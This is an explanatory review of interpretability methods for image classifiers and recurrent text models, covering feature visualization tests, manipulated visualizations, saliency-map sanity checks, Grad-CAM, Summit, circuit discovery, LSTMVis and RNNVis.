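If an image explains a unit, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants see two photographs, one that activates an InceptionV1 channel strongly and one that activates it weakly, and have to pick the one that activates it strongly. The explanation is a set of reference images shown at the sides, which are either photographs or images synthesized with Olah and colleagues' method. Guessing would be right half the time.

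| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthesized images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest, second experiment | 73% | about 65% |

The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. Synthesized images clearly helped, since people with no reference images scored close to chance. But photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Results differed little between channels chosen at random and channels that Olah and colleagues had presented as especially interpretable.

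The test may favour photographs, because its questions are about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explaining a classifier mostly means explaining what it does with natural images. That seems right for a tool meant to find the cause of a wrong label, but synthesized images may be better for other purposes, such as predicting how a unit responds to unusual inputs.

Networks newer than InceptionV1 might have clearer units. A larger network could have room to give each feature its own unit instead of packing several into one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000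 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

Greater scale didn't improve people's scores. With photographs as references, they scored about 80% for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Scores were slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet. People scored higher with photographs than with synthesized images for every network where the researchers compared the two. This was true even for a network that had been made resistant to adversarial examples, which improved its synthesized images.

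Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the questions used the most extreme photographs in the dataset. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by drawing the questions from around the 99th percentile of activation, which is still high. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesized. So people could often recognise what activates a unit most, but this told them much less about its ordinary behaviour.

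### Images that have nothing to do with the unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose visualizations were unrelated to their behaviour on photographs. Suppose unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to donuts. The researchers trained a small classifier, *E*, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that appears during feature visualization. They then added three units that amount to

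*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*),

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*)),

*A* = ReLU(*B* + *C*),

where *k* is a very large number and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*. Unit *A* therefore responds to feathers. During feature visualization, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. The optimizer climbs the donut unit's activation and draws a donut.

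The trick works because the optimizer starts from noise and never produces an image that *E* classifies as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the units' visualizations show other units' images, or even the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that are inactive for photographs and turn on only at the much higher activation levels that synthesized images produce. With this method, the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 looked nearly the same, and accuracy didn't change.

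Such a network has to be built deliberately, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They synthesized an image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthesized images scored near 0, so the activations for a synthesized cat were about as similar to those for photographs of pizza as to those for photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

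Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The check supports this for the class units of one network and one popular method, but it doesn't directly test units in the middle layers, which analysts most need help with.

They also proved a general limit on what these visualizations can predict. Two units can both reach their maximum of 1 on the same synthesized image and their minimum of 0 on another, yet output 0.9 and 0.1 for the same photograph of a dog. Their visualizations are identical, so nobody could use them to predict which unit responds more strongly to the dog. Without further knowledge of a unit, predicting the midpoint, 0.5, gives the smallest worst-case error, which is still half the range. This remains true even if the analyst knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the standard way.

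The proof concerns guarantees, so visualizations can still be useful on average. Borowski and colleagues' participants scored 82% with them. Defenders can reasonably claim that synthesized images are good for generating hypotheses if the analyst then tests those hypotheses by other means, as with the fur detector and the baseball patch. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using the images for exploration, always together with dataset images.

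Feature visualization is much harder to defend as a way for a regulator to audit someone else's model, because a developer with something to hide could alter the network so that it passes. Looking at dataset images as well wouldn't fully solve this, since a developer can manipulate those too, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

### Automatic descriptions

People can't inspect every unit of a large network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Much recent work therefore uses software to describe what units respond to.

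*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces how these methods developed. Network Dissection, perhaps the first for vision networks, matches each unit to concepts in a labelled dataset. Because many units respond to unrelated things, later methods allow combinations of concepts, such as "cat OR dog", or weighted sums, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Others use a language model to describe the images that activate a unit most strongly in free-form text. MAIA, an automated agent, can also generate or edit images and observe how the unit responds, much as Carter and colleagues did by hand.

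The methods of 2026 mostly build on this pattern. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label units in both convolutional networks and vision transformers without additional training. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a language model reads a summary of a unit's top four images, runs experiments and writes a final description. If the unit responds to several concepts, the model joins them with "OR" in the description and lists a separate label for each. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the model contrasting examples as well as activating ones. This is sensible, since Borowski and colleagues' participants also did better when they saw the images that activated a channel least.

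Fluent descriptions can still be wrong, so these methods need the same kind of test as the pictures. One option is to have a model predict activations from the description alone. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoder features of vision models. A language model reads captions of image patches, along with activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation. A simulator then predicts activations from that explanation. In one example, a patch of grass scored 5 and a cloudy sky scored 6. The captions mention a "visually appealing" landscape and a "serene and peaceful" atmosphere, but if a feature responds to some fine texture, such captions might not mention it. Gemma4-12b served as both explainer and simulator, so the two could make the same mistakes.

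Another way to test a description is to generate images from it and measure the unit's response. Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, did this for neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. Images made from the descriptions drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Testing a classifier this way is easier, because the analyst can run any image through it. But this test also checks only for strong responses, so a description could pass it while missing what activates the unit moderately.

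*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that earlier human tests can't place different vision models on a common, reliable scale, which is a reason for caution about small differences such as those between Zimmermann and colleagues' networks. Its participants see synthesized images, top images and heatmaps of where a feature is active. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image, or describe in their own words what it represents. Someone may be able to click on the right patch of fur without knowing whether the feature responds to its colour, its texture or the animal.

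## Tracing an image classifier's decision through its layers

To tell whether a channel affected a particular label, an analyst needs attribution, which scores how much each part of the image or each inner unit contributed to the output. A description of what the channel responds to, even an accurate one, does not show this. Software can draw the attribution scores over the image as a saliency map, or between layers as a graph that leads from simple features to a class.

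### Saliency maps from gradients

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the main ways of computing a saliency map. The simplest is the gradient of a class's score *S* with respect to the image **x**:

*E*(**x**) = ∂*S*/∂**x**.

Feature visualization uses a gradient like this to alter an image, while a saliency map displays the gradient itself, often as absolute values. The map is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score a lot.

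Sensitivity isn't quite the same as contribution. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's value *x* up to 1 and then levels off, so that *S* = min(*x*, 1). At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel accounts for the whole score. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline **x̄**, such as a black image, to the real image:

*E*(**x**) = (**x** − **x̄**) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(**x̄** + *α*(**x** − **x̄**))/∂**x** d*α*.

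With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by *x* = 2 gives 1, the full score.

A third method, Guided Backpropagation, changes the gradient calculation by setting negative entries to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. The maps are sharp, but they hardly depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" looks almost the same as the map for "dog".

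### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, fixed this problem by moving the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Channels there respond to things like object parts, and their grids still record where in the image the parts are. If *y* is the class score and *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the activation of channel *k* at one of *Z* grid positions, the channel's weight is its average gradient:

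*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The map is a weighted sum of the channels' grids, with negative values set to zero:

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ).

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those values probably belong to other classes. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network, and software stretches it to fit the photograph.

Here is a made-up example with two channels on a 2-by-2 grid.

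| Position | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.3 for channel 2. At the bottom left, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. At the top right it is −0.9, which the ReLU turns into 0. A drawback of averaging is that a channel that supports the class in one place and counts against it in another can end up with a weight near zero.

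Grad-CAM needs no retraining and works on any network with convolutional layers, including those of reinforcement learning agents. Its predecessor, CAM, required a particular architecture that reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's maps by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with the object's true position. The error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on the plain gradient. But this test only measures whether the bright region matches the object. If a network recognised a fish by the hands holding it, a map that correctly highlighted the hands would fail.

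### Maps that survive scrambled weights

Many saliency maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network, also traces outlines. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

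The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. When the researchers scrambled the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed, even once every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the bird shows through even if the gradient is random. Someone looking at the map without its signs could easily mistake it for an explanation.

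Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges appear on the map for a very simple network, with one 3-by-3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern, and therefore the gradient, stays the same across an evenly coloured region but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up whatever the filter has learned.

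Two replies defended Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the tests. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a random network's map may highlight it, as a correct map would. They trained a network on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. This shows that the method can respond to training, though the evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye. The result doesn't help an analyst who has an ordinary photograph of one object, because the maps of trained and random networks may still look alike.

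Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. One of its similarity measures depends on the covariance between the two maps, so maps of pure noise get nearly perfect scores. Their other objection was that scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake dark whatever the upper weights are. When Binder and colleagues blurred image patches in order of their attributed importance, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output much better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did. However, their argument about lower layers doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled those layers too.

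Both replies accept that an explanation should depend on the model. The usual view now, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts it, is that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP score patches cut from the image in advance. After two networks were completely randomized, the pixel rankings in these methods' maps had changed a lot, but the maps still had a structural similarity of about 0.86 to the originals because the patches were the same.

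Recent medical studies combine several controls. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) compares saliency maps of mammograms with maps from randomized networks and with a filter that marks conspicuous spots without using a classifier. To test whether the classifier uses a lesion, the researchers fill it in from the surrounding tissue and check whether the score drops more than when they fill in regions of the same shape elsewhere. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the true one.

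### Attribution to channels and groups of neurons

A saliency map can highlight a dog's ear without showing which channels responded to it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combines attribution with feature visualization so that an analyst can see both the region and the channels. Its interfaces for GoogLeNet represent each channel by a synthesized image instead of a number. For any position in a photograph, a "semantic dictionary" lists the channels active there, strongest first. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, some of the synthesized images clearly show floppy ears.

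The software estimates a unit's effect on a class by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of the class score. Adding these products over all channels gives a score for each position, and adding them over all positions gives a score for each channel. In the two-channel example, the position scores are 3.2, −0.9, 1.0 and −0.3, and the channel scores are 4.4 and −1.4. Each set adds up to 3.0, but neither set shows that channel 1 contributed 3.2 at the top left and 1.2 at the bottom left.

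The analyst can hover over a position to see which classes it supports, or click a channel to see the lower-layer channels that contributed to it and the higher-layer channels it supports. But a layer has hundreds of channels, and Olah and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to go through those with small effects.

They therefore grouped neurons using non-negative matrix factorization. The software arranges a layer's activations in a matrix **A**, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

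**A** ≈ **WH**.

With 196 positions, 512 channels and six groups, **W** has 196 rows and six columns, and **H** has six rows and 512 columns. Each column of **W** is a heatmap showing where a group is active, and the matching row of **H** lists how much each channel belongs to the group. Together, the two matrices replace about 100,000 numbers with about 4,200.

The software has to compute new groups for each photograph. The groups also depend on which values it factorizes. Olah and colleagues factorized the activations, which favours groups that describe what the layer detects, so a large group may have little effect on the label. Factorizing the attributions instead would favour groups that contributed to the label.

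Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative and had two main worries. First, a single picture of a neuron can mislead when the neuron responds to unrelated things. Later tests of feature visualization made this worry more serious. Second, attribution may have no single right answer when units interact. If a score is the product of two activations that both start at 0, raising either one alone changes nothing, so whichever rises last gets all the credit. They thought attribution between adjacent layers was well founded because the calculation connecting them is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attribution to high-level features was more consistent than attribution to pixels.

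### CNNVis and the connections between layers

These interfaces start from a single photograph. An earlier system, CNNVis, gives an overview of a whole network. Liu, Shi and colleagues described it in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). They designed it over twelve months with a team of six deep learning researchers, some of whom were also co-authors.

CNNVis treats the network as a graph of neurons joined by weights and condenses it to fit on a screen. It divides the layers into groups at each pooling layer and displays a representative layer from each group. It then describes every neuron by its average activation for each class and clusters neurons with similar averages. For a dataset with ten classes and 50,000 training images, this means comparing ten numbers per neuron instead of 50,000.

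Each cluster appears as a large rectangle with two alternative displays. One shows the image patches that activate the neurons most, with bigger patches for more important neurons. The other shows a matrix of neurons and classes, coloured by average activation, with similar neurons in neighbouring rows. An analyst who disagrees with the clustering can drag a neuron from one cluster to another.

Drawing millions of connections would make the chart unreadable, so CNNVis bundles them. For each pair of clusters in neighbouring layers, it averages the positive and negative weights separately, because weights of 0.8 and −0.8 would otherwise average to zero and a strong connection would disappear. It then selects the connections with the strongest average and those nearly as strong. Among these, it searches for a set of input clusters that all connect to the same set of output clusters, and draws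 their connections as one bundle. It sets those connections aside and repeats the process until only weak ones remain, which it hides by default.

One of the researchers used CNNVis on a network that had stopped learning. The display of weight changes showed that the weights were hardly changing outside the top two layers. The weights were mostly negative, and many neurons had zero activation for every class. The layers received only non-negative values from the ReLUs below them, so negative weights produced negative sums. The next ReLUs turned these sums into zeros, and neurons that always output zero receive no updates.

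The researcher added batch normalization, which rescales the sums before each ReLU. The network then trained successfully and reached an error of 9.43%, compared with 11.33% for the design it was based on. This result supports the diagnosis, but batch normalization speeds up training in many networks, so it might have helped for other reasons.

CNNVis draws the weight of each connection, which does not show how much the connection contributes for a given image. If the input neuron is inactive, even a connection with a large weight contributes nothing.

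### How Summit builds a graph for a class

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) used activations to measure connections and scaled the approach to the 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It builds one graph per class, covering nine main layers of InceptionV1. The paper calls these attribution graphs, a name researchers now also use for graphs that trace how a language model responds to a single prompt.

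The first step finds the channels that are most active for the class. For each image, Summit takes the maximum activation in each channel's grid and divides it by the sum of the maxima in the layer to get the channel's share. It then records channels, starting with the largest share, until their shares add up to 3%. In a layer of 500 channels the average share is 0.2%, so Summit records at most about 15 channels per image, and fewer if some are much more active than others. Finally, for each channel *j*, it counts the images of class *c* for which it recorded that channel, giving *A*(*c*, *j*).

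Next, Summit measures how channels in one layer influence those in the next. Before the ReLU, the grid of channel *j* is a sum of contributions from the channels below:

*Y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *X*ᵢ ∗ *K*ᵢⱼ,

where *X*ᵢ is the grid of channel *i*, *K*ᵢⱼ is the part of *j*'s filter that applies to it, and ∗ stands for sliding the filter across the grid. Each term is itself a grid, and its maximum is the influence of *i* on *j*. For every image and every channel *j*, Summit records the five most influential channels below. The number of images of the class that recorded a pair is the weight of that connection, *I*(*c*, *i*, *j*).

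The resulting graph has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections. To choose the important ones, Summit uses personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. It models a random walk that usually follows a connection, chosen in proportion to its weight, but sometimes jumps to a channel chosen according to a list of preferences. In the standard form, the score of channel *v* is

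*r*(*v*) = (1 − *d*) *p*(*v*) + *d* Σᵤ *r*(*u*) *w*(*u*, *v*) / Σₖ *w*(*u*, *k*),

where *p* holds the preferences, *w* the connection weights and *d* the probability of following a connection. Summit takes the preferences from the counts *A*, divided by the largest count in each layer. Channels score highly if they are often strongly active or well connected to other high-scoring channels. After 100 rounds, Summit keeps the top channels of each layer until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score.

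Finally, Summit draws the remaining graph with one row per layer and the last layer at the top. Each channel appears as a synthesized image, sized by its count, and thicker lines mean greater influence. Hovering over a channel highlights its connections and shows the ten image patches that activate it most. A linked UMAP plot shows which classes have similar activation counts.

### People in the graph for a fish

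InceptionV1 accurately classifies photographs of the tench, a yellow-brown fish, but its attribution graph surprised Hohman and colleagues. The early layers had no fish or water features but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Fish and scale detectors first appeared in a middle layer, and they covered only the fish's body, not its eyes or fins. The researchers then checked the dataset and found most of the tench photographs show a person holding the fish.

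The comparison class was the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph contained no people, but many textures such as stripes and quills.

The network may be relying on a spurious cue, one that correlates with the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with being a tench. If so, it might fail to recognise a tench in a pond. As with the pneumonia model, accuracy on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem if the test photographs also showed people holding their catch.

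However, the graph doesn't establish that the network relies on hands. Summit measures which channels are active in tench photographs and which channels feed them, but it never uses the score for "tench". If most photographs of a class contain hands, hand detectors can appear in that class's graph even if the output layer gives them no weight. Similarly, Hohman and colleagues found five channels in Summit's results that were strongly active whatever the image, including one that responds to the image's frame. These channels wrongly appeared important for many classes until the researchers excluded them.

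Like a class average, the graph hides differences between images. If some photographs show a fish in someone's hands and others show one under water, the graph contains both routes, although few photographs may activate both. The graph also leaves out channels that suppress others, because Summit records only the largest values.

### Testing the connections

Later researchers have tested such connections more directly. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) draws a graph of concepts across layers and uses statistical tests with sets of random images to guard against chance patterns. These tests don't show what would happen if a connection were removed. Pruning comes closer to showing this. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes methods that remove groups of weights, such as whole convolutional kernels, to find a circuit, which is a small subnetwork that performs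 some task.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, tested individual connections in two vision transformers. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later components read, so a connection is the contribution of one component to the input of another. The researchers ran the network on a photograph **x** and on a copy **x̃** in which software had painted over the object. They then gave each component *v* the input

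Σᵤ [*e*(*u*, *v*) *r*ᵤ(**x**) + (1 − *e*(*u*, *v*)) *r*ᵤ(**x̃**)],

where *r*ᵤ is the contribution of component *u*, and *e*(*u*, *v*) is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Connections outside the circuit therefore carry what they would carry if the object were missing. The procedure tries connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the class score.

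For one of the transformers, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class. But when Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with other images of the same class, the circuits overlapped only partly, sharing 60% to 80% of all the connections in either circuit. The researchers take this as a sign that the network has several ways to do the same thing. The search itself could also explain some of the difference, since discarding one connection can make another indispensable. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat a single graph as the only mechanism for a class.

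Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to change the network's behaviour. In a typographic attack, someone adds a written word to an image so that the network labels the image with that word. They found the circuits that carried the text's effect and suppressed them. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect, which is good evidence that the researchers had found connections the attack depends on. Defending against text around the image's border reduced accuracy on normal images more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

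This kind of test can find different cues depending on what the software paints over. Żukowska and colleagues deliberately kept the background the same in both versions so that connections carrying background cues would make no difference and drop out. If the software removed only the fish from a tench photograph, the hands would remain in both versions, and the circuit would probably leave out the cue that the Summit graph revealed. To test that cue, the software would have to paint over the hands and leave the fish.

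## Reading the memory of recurrent text predictors

An image classifier receives the whole image at once, but a recurrent text predictor's next prediction may depend on something hundreds of characters back, which it can retain only in its hidden state vector. Visual analytics systems for recurrent models therefore show how this vector changes as the model processes the text.

### How one dimension can hold a fact

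The simplest recurrent network computes

**h**ₜ = tanh(**Wh**ₜ₋₁ + **Vx**ₜ),

where **x**ₜ is the vector for the current word or character, **W** and **V** are learned weights, and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Every step mixes all the old dimensions together and squashes the result, so a fact stored in one dimension is easily lost. Training is hard for a related reason. Gradients that pass back through many steps tend to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

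Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, reduce both problems by adding a second vector, the cell state **c**ₜ:

**c**ₜ = **f** ⊙ **c**ₜ₋₁ + **i** ⊙ **g**,

**h**ₜ = **o** ⊙ tanh(**c**ₜ),

where ⊙ means multiplying dimension by dimension. At every step, the network computes **f**, **i**, **o** and **g** from the current input and the previous hidden state. The first three are gates, with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate **f** sets how much of the old cell value stays, the input gate **i** sets how much of the new candidate value **g** to add, and the output gate **o** sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant that uses a single vector and takes a gated average of its old value and a new one.

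Suppose one cell records whether the text is inside quotation marks. At the opening mark its gates are *f* = 0 and *i* = 1 and the candidate is *g* = 1, so the cell becomes 1. At each ordinary character *f* = 1 and *i* = 0, so the cell stays at 1. At the closing mark both gates are 0, which resets the cell to 0. Real forget gates never quite reach 1, and small differences in *f* greatly change how long the cell keeps its value. With *f* = 0.999, a cell still has 79% of its value after 230 characters. With *f* = 0.99 it has 10%, and with *f* = 0.9 it drops to 10% after only 22 characters.

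### Cells for quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for such cells in networks that predict the next character. They trained one set of networks on *War and Peace* and another on the Linux kernel's source code. They then printed passages and coloured each character by tanh(*c*) for one cell, from red at −1 to blue at 1.

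Some of the coloured passages are easy to interpret. One cell starts each line at a high value and decays with every character until the next line break, so it works as a line-length counter. Others turn on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grows stronger as code becomes more deeply indented. The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although gradients reached back only 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter quotations and generalise to longer ones.

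They also tested whether the networks' predictions depend on distant text by comparing the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which uses only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in *War and Peace*, and at predicting closing brackets in code. Its advantage on closing braces grew until the opening brace was about 60 characters back, then slowly shrank. The network must therefore carry information across more than 20 characters, but the comparison doesn't show that the readable cells carry it. A direct test would be to zero the line-length cell and see whether line-break predictions get worse.

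Karpathy and colleagues found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time, and concluded that the cells with these gates are nearly perfect at accumulating and keeping values. That cut-off is too low to support the conclusion for long quotations, since a cell whose gate stays at 0.91 loses 90% of a stored value in about 25 characters.

Most cells were not readable. In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy estimated, apparently informally, that about 5% were readable, which would be about 77 cells in a network with three layers of 512. He called some of his interpretations "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state spreads most of its information over many dimensions.

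### LSTMVis

Instead of looking through cells one by one, an analyst can start with a phrase and ask which dimensions respond to it. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built an interface for this. It draws each dimension as a line that rises and falls above the text, and the search works as follows:

1. The analyst selects a phrase running from word *a* to word *b*, and a threshold *ℓ*.
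2. The software finds the dimensions that are "on", meaning at or above the threshold, at every word of the phrase: *S*₁ = {*c* : *h*ₜ,*c* ≥ *ℓ* for all *a* ≤ *t* ≤ *b*}.
3. If the analyst wishes, it drops any dimension that is also on just before or just after the phrase.
4. It computes the same kind of set, *S*₂, for other stretches of the corpus and ranks them by how many dimensions they share with the selection, |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂|. Ties go to stretches with fewer additional dimensions on, and then depend on length.
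5. It lists the 50 best matches beside annotations such as parts of speech.

In a made-up example with four dimensions, the analyst selects "a small dog", sets the threshold to 0.5 and requires the dimensions to be off before and after the phrase.

| Dimension | Yesterday | a | small | dog | barked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | kept |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | kept |
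| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | dropped: on before and after |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | dropped: on only at "small" |

So *S*₁ = {1, 2}. Suppose that elsewhere in the corpus the sets are {1, 2} for "the old red car", {1, 2, 4} for "her brother" and {2, 4} for "has eaten". The first two phrases each share two dimensions with the selection, and "the old red car" ranks first because it has no other dimension on. "Has eaten" ranks last because it shares only one. The annotations show that the top two matches are noun phrases, although they have no words in common with the selection. The analyst can guess that dimensions 1 and 2 together mark noun phrases.

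The guess depends on the settings. At a threshold of 0.65, the rule excludes dimension 1 because its value at "dog" is only 0.6. It also ignores dimensions with strongly negative values, even if they are just as informative.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of nested parentheses, where they knew what the network had to track. When they selected the start of the fourth level of nesting, the tool picked out several dimensions, and the matches were other stretches at that level. They then used it on an LSTM with two layers of 650 dimensions, trained to predict the next word of news text. The matches for "a very marked improvement" were all noun phrases of various lengths, and the matches for "has invited" were the beginnings of verb phrases.

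To follow this up, the team worked outside the tool, computing *S*₁ for every annotated phrase in part of the corpus and projecting the sets with PCA, which separated noun phrases from verb phrases. This is much better evidence than a few matches because it covers every phrase, but it is still only an association. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, so an untrained network might also separate them to some extent, as Rauber and colleagues' untrained network did with handwritten digits.

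Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single dimension with a clear meaning in ordinary text and DNA, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. But in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single dimensions turned on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved. The tool also helped a researcher debug a model that predicted where proteins bind to DNA. The researcher noticed that one layer was using very few of its dimensions, and that another showed artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer.

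Strobelt and colleagues evaluated LSTMVis by putting it online and tracking how people responded. About 5,600 people visited in the first week. After 300 days, around 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub and more than 95 had copied it to modify it. But only about 10% of visitors tried the demo, and most of those stayed with the examples from the introductory video. The team used the feedback to improve the design. These figures measure interest in the tool, not whether its users reach correct conclusions about a network.

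### Grouping units and words in RNNVis

With LSTMVis, the analyst needs a phrase to start from. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted an overview of the whole memory, and their system, RNNVis, describes every hidden unit by the words that change it most. The change at step *t* is

Δ**h**ₜ = **h**ₜ − **h**ₜ₋₁.

The same word can cause different changes in different contexts, so the software averages over all occurrences of the word *w* to estimate the expected response:

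**s**(*w*) = E[Δ**h**ₜ | *w*].

Changes in the hidden state are natural to measure because they add up. If the hidden state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of all the changes, and the score of a class with output weights **u** is **u** · **h** = Σₜ **u** · Δ**h**ₜ. Each term in the sum is one word's share of the score. For an LSTM, the software uses changes in the cell state instead.

The result is a large table with a row for every word and a column for every unit. RNNVis treats the table as a network of links between words and units and co-clusters it, which means grouping words and units at the same time so that strongly linked ones end up in matching clusters. On screen, each cluster of units is a rectangle of small squares, which Ming and colleagues call a memory chip, and each cluster of words is a word cloud. Orange links show positive responses and blue show negative ones.

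In a network trained on news text without grammatical labels, one cloud held mostly prepositions such as "with" and "for", and another held "would", "could" and "should".

One of the researchers used RNNVis on a GRU with 50 units that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The two word clouds matched the two sentiments, but obvious words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative one. He suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well, and found that positive reviews outnumbered them by about three to one. After he balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9% and the missing words appeared. He found a real problem using the display, though counting the labels would also have revealed it. Ming and colleagues don't make clear whether they rebalanced the test reviews too. If they did, the two accuracies aren't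 directly comparable.

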